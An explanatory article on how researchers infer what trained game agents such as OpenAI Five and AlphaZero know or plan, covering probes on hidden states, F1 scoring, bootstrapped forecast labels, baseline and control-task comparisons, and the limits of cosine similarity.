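# How to tell what a trained game agent knows and plans from its internal states

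## What it means to say that a game agent knows or plans something

A trained game agent is a program that has learned to play a game by trial and error, rather than by following a strategy written by a programmer. It learns through reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, the game returns rewards such as points or a win, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone and beat a leading program at each. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019.

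Training a game agent produces a neural network, which is in effect a very long list of numbers, none of them labelled "plan", "goal" or "rule". People who watch these agents play readily say that they know and plan things, but it is less clear what would make such a statement true or how anyone could check it.

### The parts of an agent

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes play as a loop. The game sends the agent an observation, the agent updates an internal state, and the agent's policy picks the next action by turning that state into probabilities over possible actions. In chess the observation is the board, and in Dota 2 it is about 16,000 numbers that encode roughly what a human player could find out by looking around the screen.

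Most such agents also produce a value estimate, a forecast of the reward still to come if the agent keeps playing as it does now:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways the game might go. For a chess agent that is rewarded only at the end of the game, the value is a number between −1 (a sure loss) and +1 (a sure win).

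The hidden state is the set of numbers that the network holds internally between the observation and these outputs. A typical chess network recomputes them for every board. A Dota 2 agent needs memory because its team sees only the part of the map near its own units. OpenAI Five, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), has a recurrent layer, an LSTM with 4,096 units, whose contents carry over from one step to the next. The network computes both the policy and the value estimate from the same numbers in this layer.

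The agent trains through self-play, which means it plays against copies of itself. OpenAI Five played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest. Nobody gives the agent good plans to copy, although Berner and colleagues did reward some events short of winning, such as kills and gathered resources.

Some agents add a search that runs outside the network. AlphaZero's is Monte Carlo tree search, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. Before each move the program grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. A single simulation walks down this tree, and at each position it favours moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to high value estimates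 so far. At the end of the branch the network evaluates the position, and the program adds that estimate to the averages of the moves that led there. After many simulations the program chooses its real move according to how often the simulations visited each candidate. Training then pulls the network towards the results of the search by minimising

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

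where $z$ is the actual result of the game, $v$ the network's value estimate, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the move probabilities that came out of the search, and $\mathbf{p}$ the move probabilities that the network gives without it. The last term discourages large weights.

AlphaZero as a whole program compares alternatives, which anyone can confirm by reading its code. It is much harder to tell what its network does on its own in one pass over one board. OpenAI Five has no search outside its network, so any planning it does must happen inside the network.

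### Why the knowledge is hard to read

OpenAI Five acts about 20,000 times in a game, choosing each time among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero it controls. By comparison, a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves, with around 35 legal choices at each. OpenAI Five's actions are primitive ones, such as moving to a spot, attacking a target or casting a spell. No action means "take the middle tower", so a log of the agent's actions records thousands of small steps but not their purpose.

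In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent units of behaviour larger than a single action. In the best-known version, the options framework, each option is a routine that runs over many steps, with its own rule for acting and condition for stopping. If an agent had an option for attacking a tower, a researcher could see its current subgoal by checking which option was running. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, point out that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, a StarCraft agent, reached superhuman play without such units, and they ask what inside the network has taken their place.

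What a game agent knows or plans is not obvious from its hidden state. A fact about the game can be stored as a pattern across hundreds of the 4,096 numbers, and each of those numbers can be part of other patterns too. Good play doesn't guarantee a tidy arrangement either. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) disputes the common assumption that a network which performs better must also represent its subject better. It proposes that networks often store one regularity in several disconnected pieces and tangle together features that should be independent. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds that the tidy arrangement is rare among all those that solve a given problem. This is a hypothesis about networks in general and may not hold for a particular game agent, but it is a good reason to examine the agent's internal states rather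 than infer what they contain from its score.

### Why the score does not settle it

A high score shows that an agent has learned something that works, but two agents can earn the same score from different knowledge. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that choose actions through a decision tree a person can read. In Pong, a video game with two paddles and a ball, the tree depended on the height of the opponent's paddle and made little use of the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%.

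Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Their readable agent and ordinary deep networks both fell to the level of random play. An agent trained without information about the opponent could play both versions of the game. Scores on ordinary Pong would have revealed little of this difference. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's output, had not helped either. For the deep networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that follows the ball.

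Two agents trained on CoinRun, a platform game, form a similar pair. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end generally ignored a coin placed elsewhere and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins placed across the last fifth of the level during training, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. Both agents would get the coin on a standard level, where it is at the far end.

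In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same thing across many Atari games. They mostly made the games easier, for example by stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes did better on 13 of 15 altered versions and worse on the other two. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its performance on ten of the 15.

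These drops are weaker evidence than the Pong result, because a network can fail on an unfamiliar screen for reasons unrelated to any cue it used before. In Pong, the researchers could read the cue in the decision tree. Blüml and colleagues note that performance also falls when the opponent stays on screen but moves differently.

The same caution applies at the top level of play. After OpenAI Five beat the champions, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. Berner and colleagues wrote that the win over the champions "does not prove a broad understanding", and Go programs far stronger than humans have since lost to opponents who play strangely.

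### One attack, four claims

Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers a minimal alternative to defining "knows" by the agent's score, one that does not require feelings or words. Freeborn says a system understands a property of something when it contains an internal model that tracks the property without merely memorising cases, when stable links connect the model to the thing, and when the system can use the model to derive predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, and he suspects that deep networks mostly have a "fractured" kind, which is reliable in some areas and only weakly unified. If so, whether an agent knows something may have no single answer for all positions. His account also implies that the agent must have the model and be able to use it, so a forecast that only a researcher can extract does not qualify.

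Suppose an agent in a game like Dota 2 walks its hero out of friendly territory towards an enemy tower, and forty seconds later the hero begins to attack it. A commentator says that the agent planned the attack. (Raiman and colleagues displayed forecasts of this sort for OpenAI Five, as lines on the map from each hero to the buildings it would attack within a minute.) The commentator's remark runs together four claims:

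- Information about the coming attack is decodable from the hidden state during the walk.
- The network computed that information, rather than the tool that read it out.
- Play depends on it: the hero walks that way because of it.
- It came from search, that is, from comparing this attack with other things the hero might have done.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, and many loose claims about planning agents come from treating it as if it were.

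### Decoding the attack, and scoring the decoder

Researchers usually decode a hidden state with a probe, a small and typically linear model trained to predict a chosen label from the hidden state while the network itself stays fixed. For the tower, the researcher records many games and saves the hidden state at each moment, labelling it 1 if the hero attacked the tower within the next 60 seconds and 0 if not. A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the hidden state and turns the weighted sum into a score for whether an attack is coming. The researcher then tests the probe on whole games that were left out of training. Moments a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so if moments from the same game were in both the training and test sets, the probe could score well by memorising the training examples.

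The attack is decodable if the probe predicts it in those new games clearly better than a guess based on how often attacks happen. If the probe does no better, it has not decoded the attack, but a more flexible probe might.

"Better than a guess" needs care when the event is rare. Take 1,000 moments from new games, of which 20 came before an attack, and a probe that raises the alarm 30 times:

| | Attack followed | No attack followed |
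|---|---|---|
| Probe predicted an attack | 15 | 15 |
| Probe predicted none | 5 | 965 |

The probe is right 980 times in 1,000, an accuracy of 98%, but attacks are so rare that a "probe" that never predicts one would be just as accurate. Accuracy is therefore close to useless here, and researchers instead measure how well a probe predicts the rare event itself.

Precision is the share of the alarms that were right, 15 out of 30, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the real attacks that the probe caught, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Either is easy to inflate alone. If the researcher lowers the score at which the probe raises the alarm, it might catch 19 of the 20 attacks at the cost of 100 alarms, which lifts recall to 0.95 and drops precision to 0.19. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low unless both are decent:

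$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The original probe has an F1 of 0.60, and the version that predicts positives too readily has an F1 of 0.32. Because the threshold affects the score this much, the researcher should set it on games that are not used for scoring. Raiman and colleagues set theirs on 4,000 held-out games, then scored their decoders on 1,000 others.

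Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all the classes, with each class counting equally however rare it is. In the example, the "no attack" class has an F1 of 0.99, so the macro F1 is about 0.79. The probe that never predicts an attack has the same accuracy, but its macro F1 is about 0.49 because it scores 0 on the "attack" class and 0.99 on the "no attack" class. Macro F1 is most useful with several classes, such as when a probe has to predict which of four directions an agent will take from a square.

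### From decodable to planned

A probe can predict an attack accurately even if the network has not forecast one. The observation already contains the hero's position and the tower's position and health, and the hidden state retains much of this information. A hero a few steps from a weak tower and walking straight at it will probably attack, and a probe can learn that rule itself. Researchers therefore train a baseline probe, which is the same probe applied to the raw observation or to the hidden state of an untrained network. If the baseline predicts the attack equally well, the result is no evidence that the trained network forecasts it. If the trained network's hidden state gives much better predictions, especially early on, when the hero could still be heading for several places, the network has probably computed something that the probe could not. For a recurrent agent, the baseline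 should also include recent observations. Otherwise the hidden state might give better predictions merely because it stores where the hero has been.

A network can compute a forecast that has no effect on its play. In OpenAI Five, the policy and the value estimate share a layer. The value estimate has to predict reward, and destroyed towers bring reward, so training would favour representing a coming attack in that layer even if the policy didn't use it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) warn more generally in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* that a network may encode information without using it.

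A researcher can directly test whether the agent uses the information a probe reads by changing the hidden state during play, which is called an intervention. The researcher edits the pattern that the probe reads so that it indicates a different tower, changing as little else as possible. If the hero turns and attacks that tower, the agent's play depends on the information. If the hero walks on as before, the probe may have been reading a by-product, or the network may hold a second copy that the edit missed. If the hero wanders aimlessly, the researcher learns little, because almost any large disturbance can spoil play.

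A behavioural test checks the same claim by looking at how the agent plays. The researcher builds a position in which only an agent that can apply a given piece of knowledge will play correctly. Lovering and colleagues did this for the board game Hex, using positions that the agent wins if it uses a certain pattern and otherwise loses. They regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for saying that the agent has the concept, since some other knowledge might produce the same moves.

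Search requires more than a forecast that affects what the agent does. Suppose the forecast of the attack can be decoded, the network computed it, and editing it sends the hero elsewhere. The agent could still have chosen the attack by habit, without considering another option. Over many thousands of games, training could have tied "our team is ahead and that tower is weak" to "go there", with the hidden state holding the destination while the hero walks. In search, the network also represents other options, such as defending its own base or taking a different tower, judges how each would turn out, and chooses the attack as a result. Evidence of search would be traces of the rejected options in the hidden state, along with a change of choice when a researcher makes one of them look better. Look-ahead lies between habit and search. It means that a representation of later moves helps to choose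 the present one, whether or not the network compares alternatives. The hero's walk to the tower can look the same from the outside in all three cases.

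## Predicting future events from the hidden state of OpenAI Five

OpenAI's engineers began extracting forecasts from their Dota 2 agent well before it beat the champions. In late June 2018 they added an output that estimated its chance of winning, and by August another output could predict where a hero would be six seconds later. OpenAI (2018) presented these predicted positions as some insight into the agent's planning. They are weak evidence of planning, though, because a hero's current movement is usually enough to predict its position six seconds ahead.

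Earlier researchers had trained linear classifiers on an agent's hidden state to recover facts about the current game. Raiman and colleagues tried to predict future events, such as which enemy building a hero would help destroy, or whether the hero would soon die. They looked in the LSTM because OpenAI Five picks a new action more than seven times a second, and the LSTM's memory seemed to be one of the few things that could keep those actions consistent over a longer stretch of play. That memory should therefore contain the information that keeps a hero moving toward a particular tower.

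### Labels for events that have not happened yet

Raiman and colleagues decided against the obvious way to train such a decoder, which is to save complete games and then label each moment with what happened next. They worried that a fixed collection of saved games would generalise poorly and miss how the agent reconsiders its plans.

It also didn't fit the way OpenAI trained the agent. Berner and colleagues had found that data from whole games was sometimes hours old when it reached the machines that trained the agent, and that updates based on it were often useless or harmful. So the machines that played the games sent their data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, which splits a 45-minute game into about 80 slices. A slice might show a hero leaving its base but end long before the hero reaches a tower.

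To handle events that happen after a slice of the game ends, Raiman and colleagues borrowed the method reinforcement learning uses for rewards that arrive late. Their label is a number that is smaller the further away the event is, and they use a prediction in place of whatever happens after the slice ends.

They used the term "milestone" for an event that either happens or doesn't, such as the fall of a particular tower. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the milestone happens at step $t$ and 0 if not. The label is

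$$y_t = \max(\gamma \cdot y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. Working backwards, the label is 1 at the event, $\gamma$ one step earlier, $\gamma^2$ one step before that, and $\gamma^T$ at a distance of $T$ steps. Raiman and colleagues set $\gamma = 1 - \frac{1}{900}$. A step lasts 0.133 seconds, so an event 60 seconds away is 450 steps away, and its label is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{900}\right)^{450} \approx 0.61$$

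| Time until the event | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 75 | 0.92 |
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
| 2 minutes | 900 | 0.37 |
| 5 minutes | 2,250 | 0.08 |

Rewards can arrive repeatedly, so their labels add up:

$$y_t = \gamma \cdot y_{t+1} + x_t$$

Suppose a hero will kill one enemy in 10 seconds and another in 40, and each kill counts as 1. The reward label is 0.92 + 0.72 = 1.64. If the hero instead reaches the same spot on the map at those two times, the milestone label is 0.92, because it is the maximum of the two values, which comes from the nearer event.

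The reward label is an example of a general value function, which *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) defines as the expected discounted sum of some signal over time. In an ordinary value estimate, that signal is reward. The milestone label also fits the definition if the discount drops to zero once the event has happened. Some researchers hope to build an agent's knowledge of the world from such predictions, using simple ones as inputs to more complex ones, as *What's a Good Prediction?* (2020) describes. By contrast, OpenAI Five's decoders are separate from the network, and its policy never receives their output.

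The decoder's output for a milestone depends on both how likely the event is and how soon it would happen. An output of 0.30 could mean that a tower will certainly fall in about two and a half minutes, or that it has an even chance of falling in one minute. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading these outputs as calibrated probabilities.

### When the event falls outside the slice

Take a tower that will fall 450 steps from now, and a slice that starts now and ends after 256 steps. The tower stands throughout the slice, so every $x_t$ in it is 0. If those zeros were all the decoder had to learn from, it would learn that no attack was coming. The training procedure instead takes the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice, $\hat{y}_{256}$, and discounts it back to the start:

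$$y_0 = \gamma^{256} \cdot \hat{y}_{256} \approx 0.75 \cdot \hat{y}_{256}$$

At the end of the slice, the tower is 194 steps from falling, so a perfect decoder would output $\gamma^{194}$, or about 0.81. The label at the start of the slice would then be 0.75 × 0.81, or about 0.61, the same as the label computed from the complete game. If the decoder instead outputs 0.40, the label is 0.30, and if it outputs 0, the label is 0 even though the tower later falls.

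This method, called bootstrapping, works backwards through the game. At first, the only informative labels come from slices in which a tower falls, and the decoder learns to recognise the last half-minute before the fall. Its predictions at the end of the preceding slices then rise, which gives it informative labels for earlier moments. In principle, the labels can cover events any distance ahead, but a label for an event beyond the slice is only as accurate as the decoder's current prediction.

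Predicting the chance of winning requires the longest chain of predictions. Berner and colleagues label every moment in the last slice of a game 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. They label every moment in an earlier slice with the prediction made at the end of that slice, without a discount. The result of a 45-minute game must therefore pass back through about 80 slices, but they still found the trained predictions reasonably accurate.

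### Whether the decoders shaped the agent

Raiman and colleagues' decoders are multi-layer perceptrons, small networks that can combine their inputs in non-linear ways. OpenAI trained these extra outputs at the same time as the agent, which risks changing what the agent stores. A network learns by following gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce an error. If gradients from a decoder's error flow into the LSTM, they train the agent to store the information the decoder is meant to extract, and the researcher may then find information that is there only because of the decoder's training.

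Berner and colleagues explain in an appendix that they blocked the gradients from the predictions about buildings and about each hero's wealth. But "for historical reasons" they let gradients from the win-probability output pass into the LSTM and the rest of the agent, with a very small weight.

So searching for tower forecasts didn't put them in the hidden state. This is less clear for win probability, because OpenAI was training the agent slightly to make its chance of winning readable. Raiman and colleagues say the hidden state was not explicitly supervised to contain information about the future, which isn't quite right for winning. The extra training probably matters little, because a win brings a large reward and the value estimate already has to predict it from the same LSTM.

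Some of the predictions affected OpenAI Five's games through code outside the network. A hand-written script used each hero's predicted wealth rank to decide who should buy items for the whole team. OpenAI also chose heroes before a match by comparing the predicted win probabilities for the opening moments of every possible line-up. In the August 2018 match, the agent's predicted chance of winning was 95% for the first game and 76.2% for the second, and it won both. For the third game, the audience picked a deliberately bad line-up, the predicted chance was 2.9%, and the agent lost. Three games are too few to establish much about accuracy, and none of this is evidence of whether the policy used the information behind the predictions when it chose an action.

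### How the forecasts changed with training

Raiman and colleagues scored their decoders on several snapshots of the agent from different points in training, using 1,000 self-play games per snapshot. They scored predictions of which enemy buildings the agent's team would destroy (team objectives) separately from predictions of which of the team's own buildings the enemy would destroy (enemy objectives). F1 and recall peaked at around version 10,000 for team objectives, but kept improving for enemy objectives until training ended at version 56,000.

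The agent in these curves is almost certainly Rerun, which OpenAI trained from scratch after OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions. Berner and colleagues attribute a matching series of win-probability curves, up to version 56,000, to Rerun, whereas OpenAI Five had passed version 220,000 by the time of the match. Rerun is no worse a subject for study, since it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

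The early peak is odd if the decoders measure planning and planning makes the agent strong. Rerun's skill rating rose from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000, on a scale where a gap of about 8 points means the stronger side wins 80% of the time, yet predictions of the agent's own attacks got no better over that period. One possible reason is that defenders also improve in self-play, and a good defence makes any attack less certain. From about version 15,000, OpenAI also had heroes share much more of their rewards with the team, which may have changed who attacked what. The scores alone can't separate these explanations.

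The enemy-objective curve may also reflect how long the decoders had trained. If they trained alongside the agent, the decoders for later snapshots had more training, and bootstrapped labels take time to spread back through a game. The early peak for team objectives suggests that 10,000 versions was enough training for that task, but enemy objectives may be harder to learn.

To measure how far ahead the decoders could predict, Raiman and colleagues took each objective that a decoder correctly predicted and recorded when it first did so. Longer training made these first correct predictions earlier, and they summarise the result as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, although their abstract says "minutes". This measure is generous, because a decoder that makes many false predictions will sometimes predict an attack long before a real one, and that would count as foresight. It would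 be more informative to report precision at each distance, such as the fraction of predictions made 90 seconds ahead that came true. The choice of $\gamma$ also limits how far ahead the decoders can predict, since labels fade to 0.37 at two minutes, so the lack of longer forecasts is only weak evidence that the agent has none.

### The two games against OG

OpenAI Five and its decoders had learned from games between copies of the agent, so the match against OG in April 2019 showed how well the predictions worked against human players. Raiman and colleagues drew lines from heroes to their predicted targets. In the first game, the lines pointed to OG's towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later OpenAI Five was about to take them. By then the lines had extended to towers inside OG's base, which OpenAI Five attacked 29 seconds after that. In the second game, the lines pointed to a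 tower at the top of the map. OpenAI Five had reached it 27 seconds later, and a new line pointed to a tower on the left side of OG's base. After another 36 seconds, one of OG's heroes came to defend that tower, and the line disappeared.

Berner and colleagues describe another abandoned attack from the first game. As two of the agent's heroes attacked OG's bottom tower, the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. OG's heroes chased them off, and the predictions fell back to zero. Half a minute later, the small computer-controlled units that march towards the enemy base destroyed the tower anyway. The decoder's output therefore depended on whether these heroes would take part, not only on the tower's condition.

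Each hero has its own copy of the network and its own forecast. For several buildings, all five forecasts rose and all five heroes joined the attack. For a few others, one or two forecasts stayed low, and the replay shows those heroes busy elsewhere. This pattern may well reflect coordination, but the forecasts would tend to agree even without a common plan, because the copies share the same weights and receive nearly identical observations.

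The forecasts of winning also followed events in the first game. They dropped about five minutes in, when the agent quickly lost three heroes, and reached 95% at around 18 minutes, after it had killed three of OG's heroes. Berner and colleagues then had snapshots of Rerun replay the same game, and the curves approached the original agent's as Rerun's training went on. Two separate training runs ended with similar judgements, so the forecast is not specific to one network. It doesn't require great skill either, since the snapshot from version 5,000 was a weak player but could already roughly tell which situations lead to a win. Berner and colleagues compare it to an inexperienced spectator who can tell who is ahead.

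These examples illustrate the forecasts, but they are selected moments from two games, and Raiman and colleagues call this part of their analysis qualitative. They don't report how often a line pointed to a building that the hero then ignored.

### Similar actions, similar embeddings

Raiman and colleagues also present evidence of what the agent knows about the game's contents. OpenAI Five receives most game attributes, such as items, heroes and abilities, as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the network adjusts during training. Raiman and colleagues treated each embedding as an arrow and compared pairs by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

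The comparison used a list of pairs whose members do similar things in Dota 2. Before training, the members of these pairs were no more alike than those of other pairs. After about 5,000 steps they were clearly more alike, and their similarity kept rising until it levelled off at around 30,000 steps. The average similarity for pairs in general stayed near 0.03 throughout.

The network's design suggests why actions used in similar situations might have similar embeddings. In a diagram of the August 2018 version by OpenAI (2018), the network scores each available action by taking the dot product of an internal vector with the action's embedding, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities. Two actions with the same embedding always get the same score, so if training makes the embeddings of two item actions more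 alike, the agent has probably learned to use the items in similar situations.

Cosine similarity is an unreliable measure of this, though, because it can change while the agent's play stays the same. Suppose two actions have the embeddings (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If we divide the first number of every embedding by ten and multiply the first number of the internal vector by ten, every dot product stays the same, so the agent plays exactly as before. But the two embeddings are now (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), and their cosine similarity is 0. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that this freedom to rescale can make cosine similarities arbitrary even when the dot products are unique. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same point about invertible linear changes of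 coordinates in general, and recommends measures that these changes don't affect.

The steady average of 0.03 is somewhat reassuring, since an accident of scaling that made the chosen pairs look alike would probably have made many other pairs look more alike too. The choice of pairs is a bigger worry, because Raiman and colleagues fixed the list in advance and plotted a subset of it. Their result shows that the network came to represent some things similarly that players consider alike. A more informative test would be to mix the pairs that the network represents most similarly with random pairs and see whether an expert player can tell which are which.

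Once training stops, an item's embedding is the same at every moment of every game, so even a perfect result here would give no evidence about the agent's plans.

### Does a forecast amount to a plan?

OpenAI had expected Dota 2 to require hierarchical reinforcement learning and was surprised that far more training was enough (OpenAI, 2019). Raiman and colleagues conclude that goals and representations of larger units of action emerged in the network anyway, which would explain why hierarchical methods weren't needed. Another possible explanation is that Dota 2 requires fewer such units than people thought, and that good enough habits, applied several times a second, produce what looks like strategy.

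Berner and colleagues ask whether the agent plans to attack the tower or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. Being able to forecast the attack a minute ahead seems to favour planning, but the attack would be just as predictable if the agent had a habit, such as walking to the nearest tower after every big fight its team wins.

The same decoders also produce forecasts that aren't plans. In one sequence from the OG games, a hero runs from its attackers. The decoder at first predicts that the hero will die, and the prediction falls as the hero narrowly escapes. The agent presumably wasn't planning to die. It doesn't plan to lose its own towers either, but the forecasts of those losses were the ones that kept improving to the end of training. The method finds information about what is likely to happen, including the agent's own future attacks.

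The network may not have computed the forecasts that the decoder extracts from its hidden state. Raiman and colleagues report no baseline probe on the raw observation, which includes the position of every visible unit and building, its hit points over the last 16 steps, and, for units, the direction they face and their speed. A multi-layer perceptron could work out a good deal from this by itself. A linear decoder would have left less doubt, and it would have suited this agent because OpenAI Five computes its own outputs from the LSTM through linear projections. If only a non-linear decoder can extract a forecast, the policy can't directly use it at that step.

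Raiman and colleagues also didn't show that the LSTM carries a plan forward from one moment to the next, as they expected it to. A forecast found in the LSTM at a given moment may not have been there ten seconds earlier, since the network could work it out afresh from each new observation. Training gives some reason to suspect this. It traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so nothing directly taught the network to store a destination for use a minute later. Raiman and colleagues did not change the LSTM's contents during play, which a researcher would have to do to tell a stored plan from a fresh forecast and to learn whether the policy follows either one.

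The forecasts can still be useful. OpenAI held a cooperative game in which people played alongside copies of the agent, and Raiman and colleagues suggest that displaying the forecasts could help such mixed teams work together. A human teammate can use an accurate forecast of where the others are heading, whether or not it reflects a plan.

Later studies have filled some of the gaps, though for other agents. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) uses linear decoders on recurrent agents that forage in an open environment. The decoders predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead, and their accuracy improves as the agent trains. They also recover its past positions over the same range. This suggests that the predictions rely at least partly on the agent's memory of where it has been and which way it was going, since that memory contains much of the information needed to predict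 its future position.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) measures how much better a predictor does when it sees an agent's internal state as well as what happens in the environment. One of the agents, DRC, is a recurrent network that many researchers suspect of planning internally. Another, IMPALA, is the example of an agent that doesn't plan. The hidden state made it moderately easier to predict the next five actions of both. It didn't help with predicting an event at a marked location, perhaps because the location had no effect on reward and the agents could ignore it. Towers do bring reward in Dota 2, so predictions about them may not fail in the same way. The study suggests that the hidden state could help because it contains plans, or because it presents the situation in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw observation. Since the hidden state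 also helped with IMPALA, a decoder that predicts clearly better from the hidden state than from the raw observation hasn't necessarily found a plan.

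## Separating what the network encodes from what the probe works out

A probe is itself trained, so it can learn to work out things the network hasn't. When a probe predicts a tower attack from OpenAI Five's hidden state, the network may have forecast the attack, the probe may have worked it out from other information in the hidden state, or the attack may have been easy to predict. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering requires a comparison, and different comparisons rule out different explanations. Researchers developed most of these comparisons on language models, often with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech.

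### The same probe on the observation

A baseline probe on the raw observation tests whether the forecast was already easy to read from the network's input. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a hidden-state probe as evidence only to the extent that it beats the best classifier built on visible features of the question. It notes that probing studies omit this control more often than any other. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) included the control in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* and could predict many chess concepts more accurately from the network's inner layers than from its input.

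A weak baseline can be as misleading as none. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict which physics questions will expose a language model's reliance on shortcuts. It scores predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe beat a classifier based on the words of the question by 0.11, but it beat a simple predictor fitted to the model's uncertainty by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The equivalent baseline for a game agent would be a predictor given only the agent's action probabilities and value estimate. If that predictor forecasts the attack as well as the probe does, the probe has found nothing beyond what is already available from the agent's outputs.

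It also helps to test on cases where the obvious cue is wrong. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this with 220 requests worded to suggest the wrong capability. Hidden-state probes identified the right one 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the text-based classifiers. In Dota 2, such a test set would include heroes that walk up to a weak tower and then turn away.

For a recurrent agent, the baseline also needs recent observations, since the LSTM may retain information about enemy heroes that have gone out of sight. Supplying every observation from the last minute would require more than seven million inputs (450 steps of about 16,000 numbers each). A more practical baseline would use a summary of positions and hit points at several past moments, or be a small recurrent network trained on the observations.

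Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four language models write 2,000 stories and, at the end of each event, used the hidden state to predict the types of the events that followed. Their baselines used the same text up to that point. In all four models, the probes beat the base rate for at least four events ahead, but they clearly beat both main text baselines only for the next event. Most of the apparent foresight could therefore have come from the text already written. Raiman and colleagues' 30 to 90 seconds of apparent foresight might also shrink against such a baseline.

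The network computes the hidden state from the full history, so no baseline comparison can show that the hidden state contains information the history lacks. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of the field that a powerful enough probe can recover any property computable from the input. When a probe predicts better from the hidden state than from the baseline, the network has made the information easier to read, and in that sense one can say it computed the forecast.

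### An untrained network and invented labels

Some of that help may come from the network's design. An LSTM with random weights still mixes its inputs and retains some information about recent ones, which can make a forecast easier to read without any learning. Training a probe on an untrained copy of the network measures how much of the help comes from the design alone.

This baseline can be surprisingly strong. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested a linear probe for parts of speech on ELMo, a recurrent language model. The probe was 96.6% accurate on the model's second layer and 96.3% accurate on a version whose layers above the word representations were untrained, so accuracy alone barely distinguished the trained layers from the untrained ones.

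Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probes were recognising individual words and memorising their usual labels. To measure this, they invented a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always count as a verb. The network can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

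$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have reached most of its accuracy on the real labels by memorising. Selectivity also separated the trained and untrained networks that had looked alike. It was 31.4 points for the trained network's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. The probe on the untrained network apparently relied more on recognising words.

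A game has no vocabulary, so control labels must be assigned by something other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them by position in a sequence, which suggests using the game clock. If towers fall mostly in certain minutes of a game, a probe could predict them well just by reading the time from the hidden state. One control gives each minute a fixed random label, to measure how well the probe can exploit the clock. The other shuffles the real labels among moments from the same minute, which preserves the effect of time but removes the labels' other links to the hidden state. If the original probe uses more than time, it should clearly beat a probe trained on the shuffled labels.

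Shuffling labels across the whole dataset is a much weaker test. According to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), this shuffle checks whether the balance of labels or the fitting procedure alone could produce the score.

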